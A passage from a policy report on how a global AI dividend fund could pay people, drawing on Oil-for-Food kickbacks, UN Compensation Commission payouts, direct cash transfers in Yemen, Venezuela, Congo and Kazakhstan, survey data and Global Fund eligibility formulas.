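An audit would show that all $50 million was spent on clinics, even though total spending on clinics rose by only $10 million. In effect, the fund gave the government $40 million to spend as it liked. If the government used that money to hire teachers, the fund would have little reason to object.

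To detect the switch, the fund would need to know what the government would have spent without the grant. The government knows that figure best and has a reason to understate it. If it announced in advance that it could afford only $20 million for clinics, the whole grant would appear to be extra.

A grant can free only money that the government was already going to spend on the same purpose. If a government had planned to spend $5 million on clinics, a grant for clinics would free at most $5 million for other uses, however large the grant was. The UN's proposed Global Fund on AI might therefore free very little, because a country without reliable electricity probably has almost no AI budget to cut. A large grant for teachers' salaries would free much more, since nearly every government already pays teachers.

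### How Iraq made money from Oil-for-Food

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned Iraqi oil exports, and ordinary Iraqis soon ran short of food and medicine. In 1995 the Council created the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for such goods without giving its government the cash. Buyers paid into an account controlled by the UN, which used the money to pay Iraq's suppliers. The first oil left in December 1996 and the first supplies arrived in March 1997, according to *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission* (Wooldridge and Elias, 2003).

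Iraq kept the right to choose the oil buyers and the suppliers. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, later examined bank records and Iraqi ministry files to find out how the government had used that right. Its report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005), describes two schemes.

The first concerned oil. The UN approved an official price for each sale, and traders would often pay a little more than that, so permission to buy was valuable. Iraq at first used this permission to reward friends. Russian companies bought almost a third of the oil, and French companies bought the next largest amount. Iraq also allocated oil to foreign politicians and campaigners who opposed the sanctions. They were not oil traders, but they could pass the right to buy to one for a fee.

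In autumn 2000 Iraq began to demand a share of the extra money. Buyers had to pay a secret surcharge, usually 10 to 30 cents a barrel, mostly into bank accounts in Jordan and Lebanon that Iraq controlled. Some took cash to Iraqi embassies. On a tanker carrying two million barrels, a surcharge of 25 cents a barrel would come to $500,000. If the official price were $20 a barrel, the UN account would still receive $40 million, and the contract would look normal.

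The surcharges brought in $228.8 million. Iraq dropped them in autumn 2002, after members of the Security Council's sanctions committee insisted on setting oil prices retroactively. Traders could no longer count on a gap between the official price and the market price, and demand for Iraqi oil fell.

Kickbacks on imports earned Iraq much more. In 1999 it began charging suppliers for transport inland from the port of Umm Qasr, often at far more than the real cost. The next year it added a general charge of about 10%, which it called an after-sales-service fee. A company selling trucks worth $1 million could bill the UN account for $1.1 million and secretly pay the Iraqi government $100,000 before the trucks crossed the border, so the bribe came out of money meant for food and medicine.

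Volcker and colleagues put the transport charges at $530 million and the after-sales fees at $1.02 billion. They linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers, though some companies may not have known what their agents had paid. Some of the UN's own safeguards also failed. BNP, which held the UN's account, was also arranging finance for private oil traders and wanted to keep their business confidential. Benon Sevan, who ran the programme for the UN, had corruptly received oil allocations. When Volcker presented the findings on the UN's management to the Security Council, he criticised UN officials but also blamed member states and the Council itself (UN News, *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker*, 2005).

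The $1.8 billion total was a little under 3% of the $64.2 billion that Iraq's oil earned under the programme. Smuggling outside the programme brought in far more, $10.9 billion by a CIA estimate cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. A summary on ReliefWeb of the Volcker committee's findings describes thousands of vehicles crossing Iraq's borders with little or no inspection by the UN or neighbouring states.

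Most of the money spent on supplies bought something useful. Companies sold Iraq $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods, and the government handed out a monthly ration of basics such as flour, rice and cooking oil to nearly the whole population. The UN estimated that the ration rose from around 1,200 calories per person a day before the programme to about 2,200. This relieved a great deal of hunger, but it also left most Iraqi families dependent on rations from Saddam Hussein's government, which could take credit for food that foreigners had forced it to buy.

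### Compensation through the victims' governments

Some of the same oil money went to people Iraq had harmed. In 1991 the Security Council held Iraq liable for the direct losses from its invasion of Kuwait and created the UN Compensation Commission to pay the victims. Many were migrant workers, such as Egyptian labourers and Sri Lankan maids, who had fled without their wages or belongings. The states on the Security Council also made up the commission's Governing Council, which set the rules and approved the awards.

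A worker could not apply to the commission herself. Her government collected her form and sent it to Geneva, where a panel of experts decided how much she should get. The commission then paid her government, which had no say over the amount and had to pay her.

The UN Compensation Commission's *Distribution of Payments and Transparency* (1994) gave governments six months to pass on the money and another three to report what they had paid. To cover their costs, they could deduct up to 1.5% from the smaller individual awards ($37.50 from an award of $2,500). If a government missed a deadline without a good reason, the Governing Council could stop sending it money. Later rules required governments to return whatever they had not distributed within 12 months and, from September 2003, to submit audit certificates.

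The commission handled almost 2.7 million claims and awarded $52.4 billion, about 15% of what claimants had asked for (Gaffey, 2022, *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*).

| Type of claim | Successful claims | Amount awarded |
|---|---|---|
| People who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 852,499 | $3.15 billion |
| Serious injury, or injury to or death of a close relative | 3,935 | $13.4 million |
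| Individual losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | $5.19 billion |
| Individual losses above $100,000 | 10,673 | $3.52 billion |
| Companies | 3,703 | $26.42 billion |
| Governments and international organisations | 290 | $14.09 billion |

Individuals made up more than 99% of the successful claimants but received less than a quarter of the money. They were paid first, with everyone who had a successful claim in the first three groups receiving up to $2,500 before the commission paid anything to companies or governments. The commission paid no interest to anyone, although it took until September 2000, a decade after the invasion, to finish paying most of these smaller awards and until January 2022 to finish paying the largest award.

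In a later investigation, the commission found $82.9 million in duplicate or excessive awards, spread over about 30,000 claims. It wrote off $30.1 million, about a quarter of one per cent of what it had awarded to individuals. Roughly $50 million more stayed unpaid, mainly because governments had not found the claimants by a final deadline in September 2006. These figures exclude any money that governments or their employees took from claimants after it arrived.

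*11 years after Gulf War, Filipino victims still fighting for benefits* (Pabico, 2001) reported that only 7,155 of the 34,225 Filipinos with awards for having to leave had received full payment by June 2001, although the commission had finished paying for such claims the previous October. Many claimants did not know how much they were owed. Fixers, some of them employees of the government's own claims committee, charged 20% to 50% for their help. Even a 20% cut of $2,500 is $500, more than 13 times the permitted fee. An impostor collected one woman's first payment, and claimants accused an official of putting $683,000 in interest into an account in his own name. He denied it and said the account belonged to the committee.

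The commission seems to have used its power to stop payments. Pabico describes a long gap in which no new money for these claims reached the Philippines, while Bangladesh and Sri Lanka received theirs regularly. A Philippine official said that, as far as he knew, the suspension had not lasted very long. The suspension may have pressured the government, but it also made people wait longer for money their government had already delayed. The Philippine foreign ministry later reported that it had paid $153.1 million by September 2003, according to Bulatlat (2006). That was most of the $167.8 million the commission awarded through the Philippines.

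Pakistan's government left people out at an earlier stage. Dawn reported that a state foundation had counted 60,000 people returning from Kuwait but initially forwarded only 45,000 claims. It had advertised the scheme in a few newspapers, and many returnees from rural and tribal areas never heard of it. The foundation sent another 28,000 claims in 2003, but the commission approved only 830 and rejected the rest as bogus or duplicates. A villager who learned of the scheme too late could not appeal to the commission in Geneva, because it dealt only with governments and a few international organisations.

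The compensation for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait came entirely from Iraqi oil revenue. The Security Council took 30% of that revenue while Iraqis were short of food, then lowered the share to 25% in 2000 to leave more for humanitarian needs, and to 5% after Saddam Hussein fell. Few Iraqis had any say in the decision to invade, and under Wenar's argument about who owns a country's oil, the money belonged to the Iraqi people.

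### Claimants without a government

Some victims had no government that could file for them. The UN Compensation Commission's *Guidelines relating to paragraph 19 of the Criteria for Expedited Processing* (1991) identified Palestinians as the largest such group and included stateless people who were still in Kuwait or stranded at its borders. It called for someone to distribute forms, submit claims and make payments for them, with help from organisations that already had offices in the region.

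The UN Development Programme, the UN refugee agency and the UN agency for Palestinian refugees submitted claims through 13 offices and had to follow the same payment rules as governments. Claimants won about $54 million through these agencies. Stateless people in Kuwait City could therefore get compensation without anyone first deciding which state they belonged to.

The arrangement missed many people at first. The deadline for individual claims was 1 January 1995 (UN Compensation Commission, *The Claims*). In December 2001 the Governing Council opened a late programme for Palestinians who could show they had not had a full and effective opportunity to file (UN Compensation Commission, 2004). This time the Palestinian Authority submitted the claims, although it was not the government of a UN member state. In the first batch, 883 of 1,691 claims met that test, and the commission approved 852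 of them for $15.8 million (UN Compensation Commission, 2023). In the end, $153 million went through the Palestinian Authority, nearly three times as much as through the UN agencies.

Kuwait also asked to file late claims for the bedoun, a stateless community that had lived there for many years. The UN Compensation Commission reports that it approved 31,868 of their claims at $2,500 each, or about $80 million. Kuwait could receive the money on their behalf even though it did not treat them as citizens. An AI fund could likewise ask governments to claim for everyone living in their countries, and appoint an agency to do so where a government refuses.

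### Why one channel leaked more than the other

Iraq's government could sell its decisions about who bought oil below the market price and who supplied food at a price it had helped to set. A government that received compensation money had fewer such opportunities, because the commission had already decided who should get it and how much. An official could delay a payment or demand a cut, as happened in the Philippines, but couldn't legally award a claim to a relative.

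Some losses were also easier for people to identify than others. A kickback on a shipment of wheat made the ration slightly smaller or worse for millions of Iraqis, none of whom could tell exactly what they had lost. If a Filipino nurse's $2,500 award did not arrive, she knew how much was missing and had a reason to pursue it. Some claimants formed groups and took their complaints as far as the Philippine Senate.

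The commission's threats to stop paying were more believable than the Security Council's. The commission could suspend a government's next instalment, and most of the people affected would be worse off but not starving. The Security Council could hardly stop food deliveries to Iraq over a 10% kickback, and Saddam Hussein knew it. Companies from some of the Council's member states also profited from the trade the Council was supposed to police.

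Part of the difference may be in what investigators looked for. Volcker's committee had access to Iraqi government files after the regime had fallen. Nobody examined the accounts of the nearly one hundred governments in the compensation scheme as closely, and audit certificates became compulsory only after most of the smaller awards had been paid out. All the governments eventually filed their reports, but these are weak evidence that no official took a cut, because an official who did could have written the report himself. Kuwait's government and companies also received most of the money themselves, so for much of the $52.4 billion there was no separate claimant whom a government could have cheated.

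An AI fund could copy the useful parts of the compensation scheme by setting a fixed amount for each person and paying governments in instalments. Maintaining the list of recipients would be harder for the fund, because the commission worked from a closed list of people harmed in a single seven-month period, while an annual dividend would need a list updated for births, deaths and migration. The fund could do better than the commission at telling people what they are owed. A text message with the amount, the date and a number to call would have made the fixers' work in Manila much harder.

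## Can people be paid directly when their government objects?

A fund can pay people without their government's help, but it usually needs the government's permission, or at least its indifference. A government that objects can refuse to let staff enrol anyone, block a payment company's website, or make banks convert dollars at half their value. In Yemen, the Houthi movement held up a UN registration scheme that would have ended its control over the lists of recipients. Venezuela's opposition got cash to nearly 40,000 health workers in 2020 while President Maduro's government tried to stop it, but it had promised each of them only $300. Kazakhstan is more encouraging, since its government agreed to a foundation that paid 95,000 poor households out of disputed money that officials were forbidden to handle.

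### Five steps, and where a state can stop them

A government can interfere at every step when a fund tries to pay $100 to a mother in a poor village. The fund has to identify her, enrol her, transfer the money, convert it into local currency, and deal with her complaint if it doesn't arrive.

| Step | What the payer needs | What a hostile government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Proof that she exists and has not already claimed | Withhold its records, or forbid anyone else to collect the data |
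| Enrol | Staff who can visit her, or a website she can open | Deny visas and travel permits, block the site, threaten applicants |
| Transfer | A bank, a phone company or somebody carrying cash | Close banks, cancel licences, detain staff |
| Convert | Local currency at a fair rate | Impose a bad official rate |
| Handle complaints | A hotline, and some way to punish theft | Refuse to investigate |

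Payers that bypass the treasury still rely on the state for a good deal, including identification. GiveDirectly, an American charity that gives cash to very poor people, sends the money to SIM cards registered to a government ID, according to Context. A global fund could try to build its own identity system, but the Anthropic researcher Saffron Huang pointed out at an Asterisk magazine panel in October 2025 that little infrastructure exists for giving something to every person in the world. Scanning people's eyes would be one way to tell them apart, but Huang was not keen on it.

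Governments sometimes cut their own citizens off from banks. When M23 rebels captured the Congolese cities of Goma and Bukavu in early 2025, Congo's government closed the banks there, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Weak enforcement measures exacerbate SIM swapping in the DRC*. Residents had to rely on mobile money, which exposed them to thieves who hijack SIM cards. A fund that paid only through banks could not have paid residents of either city.

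### How $100 becomes $50

Currency conversion is the easiest step to overlook, because a government can use it to take half the money without anyone falsifying a record. Say that a dollar is worth 1,000 units of local currency on the open market, but the government makes aid agencies convert at 500. If a fund sends a mother $100, she receives 50,000 units, which buy only $50 of goods. The bank has exchanged currency worth $50 for $100, so it gains the other $50. If the central bank then buys the dollars from the bank at the same rate, the gain passes to the government, while the fund's accounts still show that it paid the mother in full.

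When aid agencies have to exchange dollars at the official rate, the share they lose is one minus the official rate divided by the market rate. In March 2021 UN agencies in Syria had to accept 1,500 Syrian pounds to the dollar when the market rate was 4,700, so they lost about 68% of whatever they exchanged.

CSIS's *How the Assad Regime Systematically Diverts Tens of Millions in Aid*, written while Bashar al-Assad still ruled Syria, estimates how much aid money was lost to the exchange rate. It reviews all 779 entries for Syria in the UN's procurement records for 2019 and 2020, and uses the contractors' locations to judge which contracts the UN had probably paid in Syrian pounds. By its estimate, nearly 51 cents of every aid dollar spent inside the country in 2020 was lost to the exchange rate. The loss was about $60 million on at least $113 million of contracts that year, and $100 million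 over the two years.

The true loss was probably larger, because the count leaves out salaries, cash assistance and all spending by charities, and the UN had hidden the contractors' names on another $75 million of contracts. How much of the money reached the government is less certain. Banks had to sell half of their hard currency to the central bank, so they may have kept some of the gain, although CSIS also describes heavy government influence over the banks.

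The UN replied that it spends most of its Syria aid in international and regional markets and had negotiated a better rate for the rest, according to The Times of Israel's *Syria lined pockets with millions in aid using distorted exchange rate*. That is a reasonable defence of food aid, since an agency can buy wheat abroad with dollars and ship it in. It would not help a cash dividend, nearly all of which must be converted into local currency before people can spend it. If a fund sent $30 each to 20 million people at half the market rate, $300 million of its $600 million would be lost in the exchange.

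Paying people in dollars avoids the exchange-rate loss where the government allows it. Lebanon's government endorsed dollar assistance when its own currency collapsed, but Syria's treated paying in dollars as a kind of treason. Bargaining over the exchange rate can also help. By September 2021, Syria's official rate had risen to 2,500 pounds to the dollar, and the gap with the market rate had narrowed to 32%. Agencies that negotiate together have a better chance than a single charity, which the government could expel.

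### When the government wants to pay: Alaska and Iran

Direct payment is easiest when the government runs it. Alaskans apply for their oil dividend every year and must have lived in the state for all of the previous calendar year. According to Yelizarova, the payment has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000. The state originally planned to pay longer-term residents more, but in 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that this treated newcomers unfairly. Since then every eligible resident, including children, has received the same amount.

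In 2016, after oil prices fell, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022. A state senator sued, but the state's Supreme Court ruled the following year that the dividend depends on the annual budget like other spending. Residents therefore had no right to the full amount, though they could at least vote the governor out.

Iran set up a much larger scheme under an authoritarian government. For decades it had kept fuel and bread very cheap, which helped people with cars more than people without them. In December 2010 it raised those prices sharply and began to pay each person 455,000 rials a month, or about $45 at the time. The government had deposited the first payments in families' bank accounts early so that people could see the money, but blocked withdrawals until the price rise took effect. More than 70 million people enrolled, nearly the whole population.

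The government then left the payment at 455,000 rials for years while prices rose. At 30% inflation, a fixed payment loses more than half its value in three years. By late 2020, Iran's payment was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate. Local prices had risen less than the dollar, so the payment bought somewhat more than the dollar figure suggests, but it had still lost most of its value.

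Inflation reduced the value of Iran's cash payments, so its leaders never had to announce a cut, and nobody could sue over one. A fund could protect people by raising payments in line with local prices or by fixing them in dollars, but a payment fixed in dollars still loses value if the government controls the exchange rate.

### An outside payer with permission: Kenya and Congo

GiveDirectly has been able to work openly for years in Kenya, where even poor families commonly use mobile money. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) studied one-time payments of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in 653 villages there, with the order of payment set at random. It found that the payments cut infant deaths by 48% and deaths among children under five by 45%. Women worked about half as much around the time of giving birth, and hospital births rose by 45%.

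Walker and colleagues found that the effect on deaths faded rapidly when the money came more than three months from the birth. A dividend paid on the same day every year would fall inside that window for only about half of all births. It would also have to be far larger than the $30 a head that the Windfall Clause might yield before anyone could expect similar results. And the women needed a hospital to go to. Caitlin Tulloch, GiveDirectly's research director, told the Asterisk panel that cash has its greatest effects where people also have things like schools and roads.

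GiveDirectly is also running a long trial in western Kenya that compares different ways of paying. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, told the same panel that people who received one to two years' income at once did better on nearly every measure than people who received the same amount in monthly instalments. They invested the lump sum in education or a business, while smaller payments tended to go to daily expenses. If a fund's managers doubt that a government will tolerate it for long, a lump sum also helps because it needs permission only once, though a single large payment is more tempting to steal.

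Over six months from August 2022, GiveDirectly staff and outside accomplices stole about $900,000 from a $7 million programme in South Kivu, a remote and violent province of eastern Congo, according to Devex's *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme*. That was about 13% of the programme's money. The Institute for Security Studies puts the figure at $1.2 million.

GiveDirectly staff took recipients' SIM cards while setting up their mobile accounts, then collected the money themselves. According to AP's *At least $900,000 stolen by employees of US-based aid group*, GiveDirectly said this was possible only because it had changed its payment process to work in such an insecure area. The charity initially counted more than 1,700 families who had lost payments, and later 1,900. In late 2023, victims told reporters that they had borrowed money expecting to repay it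 when the cash arrived. The programme was still on hold more than a year after GiveDirectly suspended it, according to The New Humanitarian's *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*.

The Congolese money went missing without any minister having to handle it. Bypassing the government removes one set of possible thieves but gives more power to whoever hands out the SIM cards. It can also leave victims with nobody to complain to except the organisation whose employees robbed them.

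### Who keeps the list in Yemen?

In late 2018 the World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, found that a local partner with ties to the Houthi authorities was systematically diverting food in northern Yemen. The Houthis control the capital, Sanaa, but most governments don't recognise them. The agency wanted to register recipients by their irises, fingerprints or faces to check who was getting the food. It already did this in areas held by the recognised government.

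In April 2019, Houthi leaders asked the World Food Programme (WFP) to stop registering aid recipients after realising that the system would bypass their supervision, according to sources quoted in *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (El Yaakoubi and Barrington, 2019). They wanted a welfare agency in Sanaa to run the registration. Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, a senior Houthi official, argued that foreign control of the data broke Yemeni law. He also pointed out that the WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were at war with his movement.

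The Houthis had an obvious interest in keeping control of the food. But any government might object to a foreign body holding a list of people's faces, families and whereabouts, because an enemy could use it in wartime. The data would be at least as dangerous in Houthi hands, since they could use it to find their opponents or threaten to cut off a family's rations. There was probably no custodian both sides would have trusted.

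In June 2019 the World Food Programme partly suspended its aid in Houthi areas, which it called a last resort. About 850,000 people in Sanaa went without its food for two months. The Houthis then signed an agreement to register nine million people, according to UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019). Deliveries resumed before registration had begun. Eight months after the suspension, the biometric system was still not running, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*. By resuming deliveries, the agency gave up most of its leverage, and it could hardly have withheld food from hungry people again to regain it.

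Another UN agency, UNICEF, paid cash across Yemen during the same war by using an old government list. Before the war, the state had paid poor families through its Social Welfare Fund, which stopped operating at the end of 2014. The World Bank financed UNICEF to pay the people already on the fund's list, according to a project summary on ReliefWeb. The first payment reached over a million families in August 2017. Staff handed out cash in envelopes in a country with more than 30 front lines, according to UNICEF USA's *UNICEF & the World Bank Get Cash Aid to Yemeni Families*.

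By October 2024 the scheme was paying 1.43 million families, in a round worth $62.5 million, according to UNICEF's *1.43 million vulnerable families supported with cash assistance across Yemen* (2024). That comes to about $44 a family. The old list may have been easier for the authorities to accept because it gave foreigners no new power to decide who was poor. But it predated the war, so it would have missed the many other families the war had made poor since 2014. The programme made its 19th and last round of payments in December 2024.

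Conditions later became much worse. The World Food Programme's *WFP Yemen Country Brief #3* (2026) called for the release of 38 staff detained by the Houthis and recorded that all UN activities in the north were still suspended. DW reported that the agency ended the contracts of its 365 remaining employees in Houthi areas. The Houthis have accused UN workers of spying, without offering evidence. A government willing to imprison aid workers can stop almost any payment that depends on them.

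### Paying Venezuela's health workers over the internet

Venezuela's opposition sent money online, so it didn't need staff on the ground. In 2020 many health workers earned only around $5 a month. Juan Guaidó, whom the United States still recognised as president, promised them $100 a month for three months from $342 million of central bank money that the United States had seized. The programme was to cost $18 million, about 5% of that sum, according to *Funds seized in U.S. help Venezuela health workers survive crisis* (Ellsworth and Sequera, 2020).

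The money went from an American bank account to Circle, a company that issues digital dollars. Guaidó's team sent these to Airtm, an online payment service, which credited each worker's account. Workers could spend the money with a virtual debit card or exchange it for bolivars at the market rate. According to Circle's own account of the scheme (2020), an ordinary bank transfer would have been converted at the government's exchange rate.

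Maduro's government ordered internet providers to block the digital wallet Airtm, so workers had to disguise their connections, according to the Miami Herald's *Venezuelans bypass Maduro's blockade using digital wallet provider AirTM*. The government also blocked the registration page. Thieves sent fake messages to collect applicants' personal data, and a public employee said his supervisor had threatened him for applying. Two of the five health workers interviewed for CoinDesk's *Here in Venezuela, doctors struggle to access aid from Crypto Platform* (2020) never managed to open the registration page.

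Over 75,000 people registered and Guaidó's team selected about 62,000. By December at least 39,437 of them, a little under two-thirds, had been able to collect money, according to Caracas Chronicles' *How Helpful Have the AN's Subsidies Been for Venezuelan Physicians?* (2020). Many were still waiting for the third payment. The scheme left out anyone who couldn't apply online or who wasn't employed in August, including a doctor who had stopped work to protect her sick father.

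The payments were large for the people who did receive them. A hospital security guard told Ellsworth and Sequera that her first two, worth nearly 20 months' salary, felt like a million dollars. But the scheme worked partly because Venezuelans already used dollars widely and Airtm had half a million customers there. The same scheme would have been much harder to run in rural Yemen.

Although the payments did not need the Venezuelan government's consent, the US Treasury had to approve every recipient, according to an opposition legislator who helped organise the programme. If an AI fund copied this model, the country hosting its bank could veto individual recipients. A frontier AI state hostile to another country could then block payments to that country's citizens as easily as their own government could.

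### Kazakhstan's BOTA Foundation

The BOTA Foundation is the best example of direct payment arranged by governments that didn't trust one another. American investigators suspected that US citizens had bribed Kazakh officials for oil rights, and in 2001 legal proceedings froze $84 million in a Swiss bank account. The United States and Switzerland didn't want to return the money to officials who might have been involved. In 2007 the three governments agreed to create BOTA to spend it on poor children and young people in Kazakhstan. Before closing in 2014, the foundation distributed or spent about $115 million.

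The agreement that set up the foundation required it to be independent of Kazakhstan's government, "its officials, and their personal or business associates". The United States and Switzerland each chose one of the seven trustees. The other five were Kazakh citizens with no ties to the government, but all three governments vetted the candidates and vetoed some. IREX, an American non-profit, managed the foundation with Save the Children, and the World Bank supervised it. Every six months, the trustees, the World Bank and the three governments all had to approve the foundation's plans before more money could leave the Swiss account.

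More than half of the money went into cash payments for families with young children or a disabled child, pregnant women and new mothers, and unemployed school-leavers. *The impact of the BOTA foundation's conditional cash transfer programme* (O'Brien, 2016) puts the cost of this part at $65 million. Volunteers found families in their own villages and helped them apply. The programme used a short questionnaire to estimate how poor they were, and staff checked 5% of households at random. Families received a bank card and a monthly payment as long as they met conditions such as sending a child to preschool.

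The foundation aimed to pay 50,000 people this way and paid 154,241. It also funded university scholarships and local charities. But when evaluators checked a list of 2,846 eligible households in one province, they found 52% had never joined the payment program, according to IREX's *The BOTA Foundation* (2015). Those who stayed out tended to be better off than those who joined.

Paying people without using the government's systems was expensive at first. In 2009 the BOTA Foundation spent $11.21 on running costs for every dollar it gave out in payments and grants, because it was still hiring staff and building a database. Over the foundation's whole life the figure averaged 46 cents, or 32% of its total spending. The World Bank's *Final Supervision Report of the BOTA Foundation* (2015) attributes part of the cost to duplicating systems that the state already had.

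In the main fraud, six of the foundation's own employees in the Kyzylorda region invented 153 households and collected about $194,000 on their behalf, by IREX's figures. That is 0.3% of the cash programme, far below the loss in Congo. Colleagues reported the fraud, and the foundation recovered all the money. But it closed its cash programme in Kyzylorda at the end of 2013, nine months before the other regions, so honest families there also lost payments.

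The payments' benefits are harder to determine. In a randomised trial, 84% of children in areas with the programme had attended preschool, compared with 70% elsewhere. But the gap had already been nine percentage points before the first payment. Evaluators suspected that families had enrolled their children early to qualify, in which case the programme caused those enrolments too. They found no measurable rise in household consumption. The payments were about $24 a month, less than 4% of the $625 a month that a typical eligible household consumed.

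The safeguards protected the money but made the trustees feel powerless. The three governments had to approve even fairly small changes, which took a long time. Some trustees stopped attending and resigned. The agreement had also called for the foundation to continue after the original money ran out, but none of the three governments supported the trustees' plan to continue it. The World Bank recommended a simpler structure and a lighter role for governments in future.

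Kazakhstan did not block the foundation, and later used parts of its design in a national welfare programme. The government had little reason to fear the foundation, whose $115 million came to about $7 for each Kazakhstani over six years, too little to build a rival political movement on. A large AI dividend would threaten a government's authority much more. Kazakhstan was less accommodating when other disputed money was returned for a youth programme. According to Eurasia Democracy, IREX's bid to coordinate that programme failed, and the contract went to a consortium led by a group whose chair was the president's eldest daughter.

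### Who gets the credit for outside money?

A ruler might tolerate direct payments if people thanked him for them. Governments gain support from their own cash programmes. In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Marco Manacorda, Edward Miguel and Andrea Vigorito compared families just above and just below the poverty cutoff for a cash programme in Uruguay. Those just poor enough to receive it were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to support the government.

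Politicians can also gain from money they didn't provide. In *Foreign Aid and Undeserved Credit Claiming* (2017), Cesi Cruz and Christina Schneider studied a World Bank-funded programme in the Philippines. Mayors had no say in which towns qualified, but in participating towns they visited villages more often, and incumbents did better at the next election.

Cash can increase support for the opposition if it makes people less dependent on the ruling party. Uganda's government chose at random which groups of young people would receive business grants of nearly $400 a person. Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala found in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (2018) that recipients became more likely to join, campaign for and vote for the opposition. They suggest that people with a secure income have less to lose by showing whom they support. An autocrat who understood this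 would have good reason to block a dividend even if he could take credit for it.

In Venezuela, both sides understood that credit for the payments mattered. Ellsworth and Sequera describe the payments to health workers as a rare concrete success for Guaidó, whose popularity was falling. Pozzebon (2020), in *Venezuelan health workers are getting cash bonuses from an unexpected source*, observed that accepting the money put the workers in the middle of a political stand-off. A fund could put its own name on every payment so that no politician could take credit for it, but that name could also get recipients into trouble if their government sees the fund as an enemy.

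### What people say they want

People in many countries seem to prefer direct payment, at least from a global fund. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* presents a 2026 survey, carried out with the Windfall Trust, of 1,041 people in 64 countries. When asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

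The same people gave almost the reverse answer about their own communities. If AI automated many jobs, 57% would want free public services such as health care and housing, while 10% would want cash. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Corruption was the most common worry about an AI fund, named by 49%, and 56% distrusted their government to do what is right.

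That explanation is plausible, but the two questions were also about different things. Someone could want a free clinic in the village and still doubt that the people running a distant fund would know how to build one. If so, the 67% overstates how far the answers support bypassing governments in general. Cash payments to everyone would still leave most of these people without the public services they wanted most.

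Asked who should run the fund, 52% of respondents preferred a team of experts while it was small, and 69% wanted a large representative council once it operated worldwide. On how to choose the council's members, 48% said mainly for expertise, 34% preferred elections, and only 11% wanted governments to appoint them. Most would start where need was greatest, even if that slowed distribution, and would help the poorest regions whether or not AI had caused their poverty.

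These figures aren't a representative poll of the world's population, and the Collective Intelligence Project doesn't claim they are. It recruited respondents through Prolific, an online research platform, so they all had reliable internet access. Two-thirds were under 35, and they were more urban than the population as a whole. They would find it easy to receive digital payments. The survey could not reach farmers without phones, who would be among the hardest people to pay directly and might well have preferred a clinic.

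## How do global health funds decide who qualifies?

Global health funds decide separately which countries' patients to help and whom to pay. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which began work in 2002, bases eligibility on a country's income and how much disease it has, so Myanmar and North Korea both qualify in 2026. If the Fund doesn't trust a government with the money, it can pay a UN agency or a charity instead. These rules have mostly protected the money, but they couldn't stop Myanmar's army from blocking aid workers' travel. They can also exclude poor patients whose countries have become richer. The Fund now has less to give, and the United States has begun making health agreements directly with governments.

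### Income and disease

The Global Fund (2024) lets every low-income and lower-middle-income country qualify for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria funding, except that countries already free of malaria cannot qualify for malaria funding. An upper-middle-income country usually also needs a high rate of the disease. For HIV, at least 1% of its people must have the virus, or at least 5% of a group at particular risk, such as people who inject drugs. For tuberculosis, it needs at least 50 new cases a year per 100,000 people, or drug resistance in at least 5% of new cases. High-income countries cannot qualify. The Fund averages income over three years, so one unusual year has less effect.

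Eligibility under these tests does not depend on how a country is governed. The Global Fund's *Eligibility List 2026* (2026) includes Afghanistan, Belarus, Eritrea, Myanmar, North Korea and Syria. Venezuela also qualifies, though the Fund had to use UN figures because the World Bank had no current income classification for it. The list has separate entries for Palestine, Kosovo and Zanzibar, which is part of Tanzania. Kosovo gets nothing in this round because its malaria burden is low and it has already had its final grants for the other two diseases.

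An AI fund could use a similar list to avoid some of the arguments over Kosovo and Taiwan. Governments may find it easier to agree on where people are ill or poor than on which places are states, especially if being on the list doesn't give anyone a vote.

### From a list to a sum of money

A country that qualifies still isn't certain of a grant. For 2026 to 2028 the Fund has $10.783 billion to divide among countries, using a method set out in the Global Fund's *Description of the Grant Cycle 8 Allocation Methodology* (2026). It first sets aside 49.6% for HIV, 31.8% for malaria and 18.6% for tuberculosis. Within each disease, it starts with this formula:

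share of country *i* = (*B*ᵢ × *C*ᵢ) ÷ the sum of the same quantity for every eligible country

Here *B* is the country's share of the disease among all eligible countries. For HIV, this is its share of the people living with the virus. *C* is 1 for the poorest countries and falls towards 0 as income per head rises. If two countries sharing $90 million had equal amounts of malaria, but *C* was 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, the first would get $60 million and the second $30 million.

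The formula resembles the Seabed Authority's inverse-income rule, but uses illness instead of population. A government could gain by exaggerating how many people were ill, but the Fund takes its figures from the World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS agency, so the government would have to mislead those agencies first.

The Fund then adjusts the results. No country may receive more than 7.5% of the total, or about $809 million, and the Fund softens steep cuts from one round to the next. A staff panel also uses its judgement to adjust the amounts for factors the formula leaves out, such as past performance and the cost of working in a war zone. The Fund's board receives a report on the largest changes.

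### Patients on the committee

A health ministry can't normally apply to the Global Fund by itself. Each country has a committee of officials, charities, aid agencies and businesses, called a Country Coordinating Mechanism. The committee prepares the application, nominates the organisation that will receive the money, and monitors its performance.

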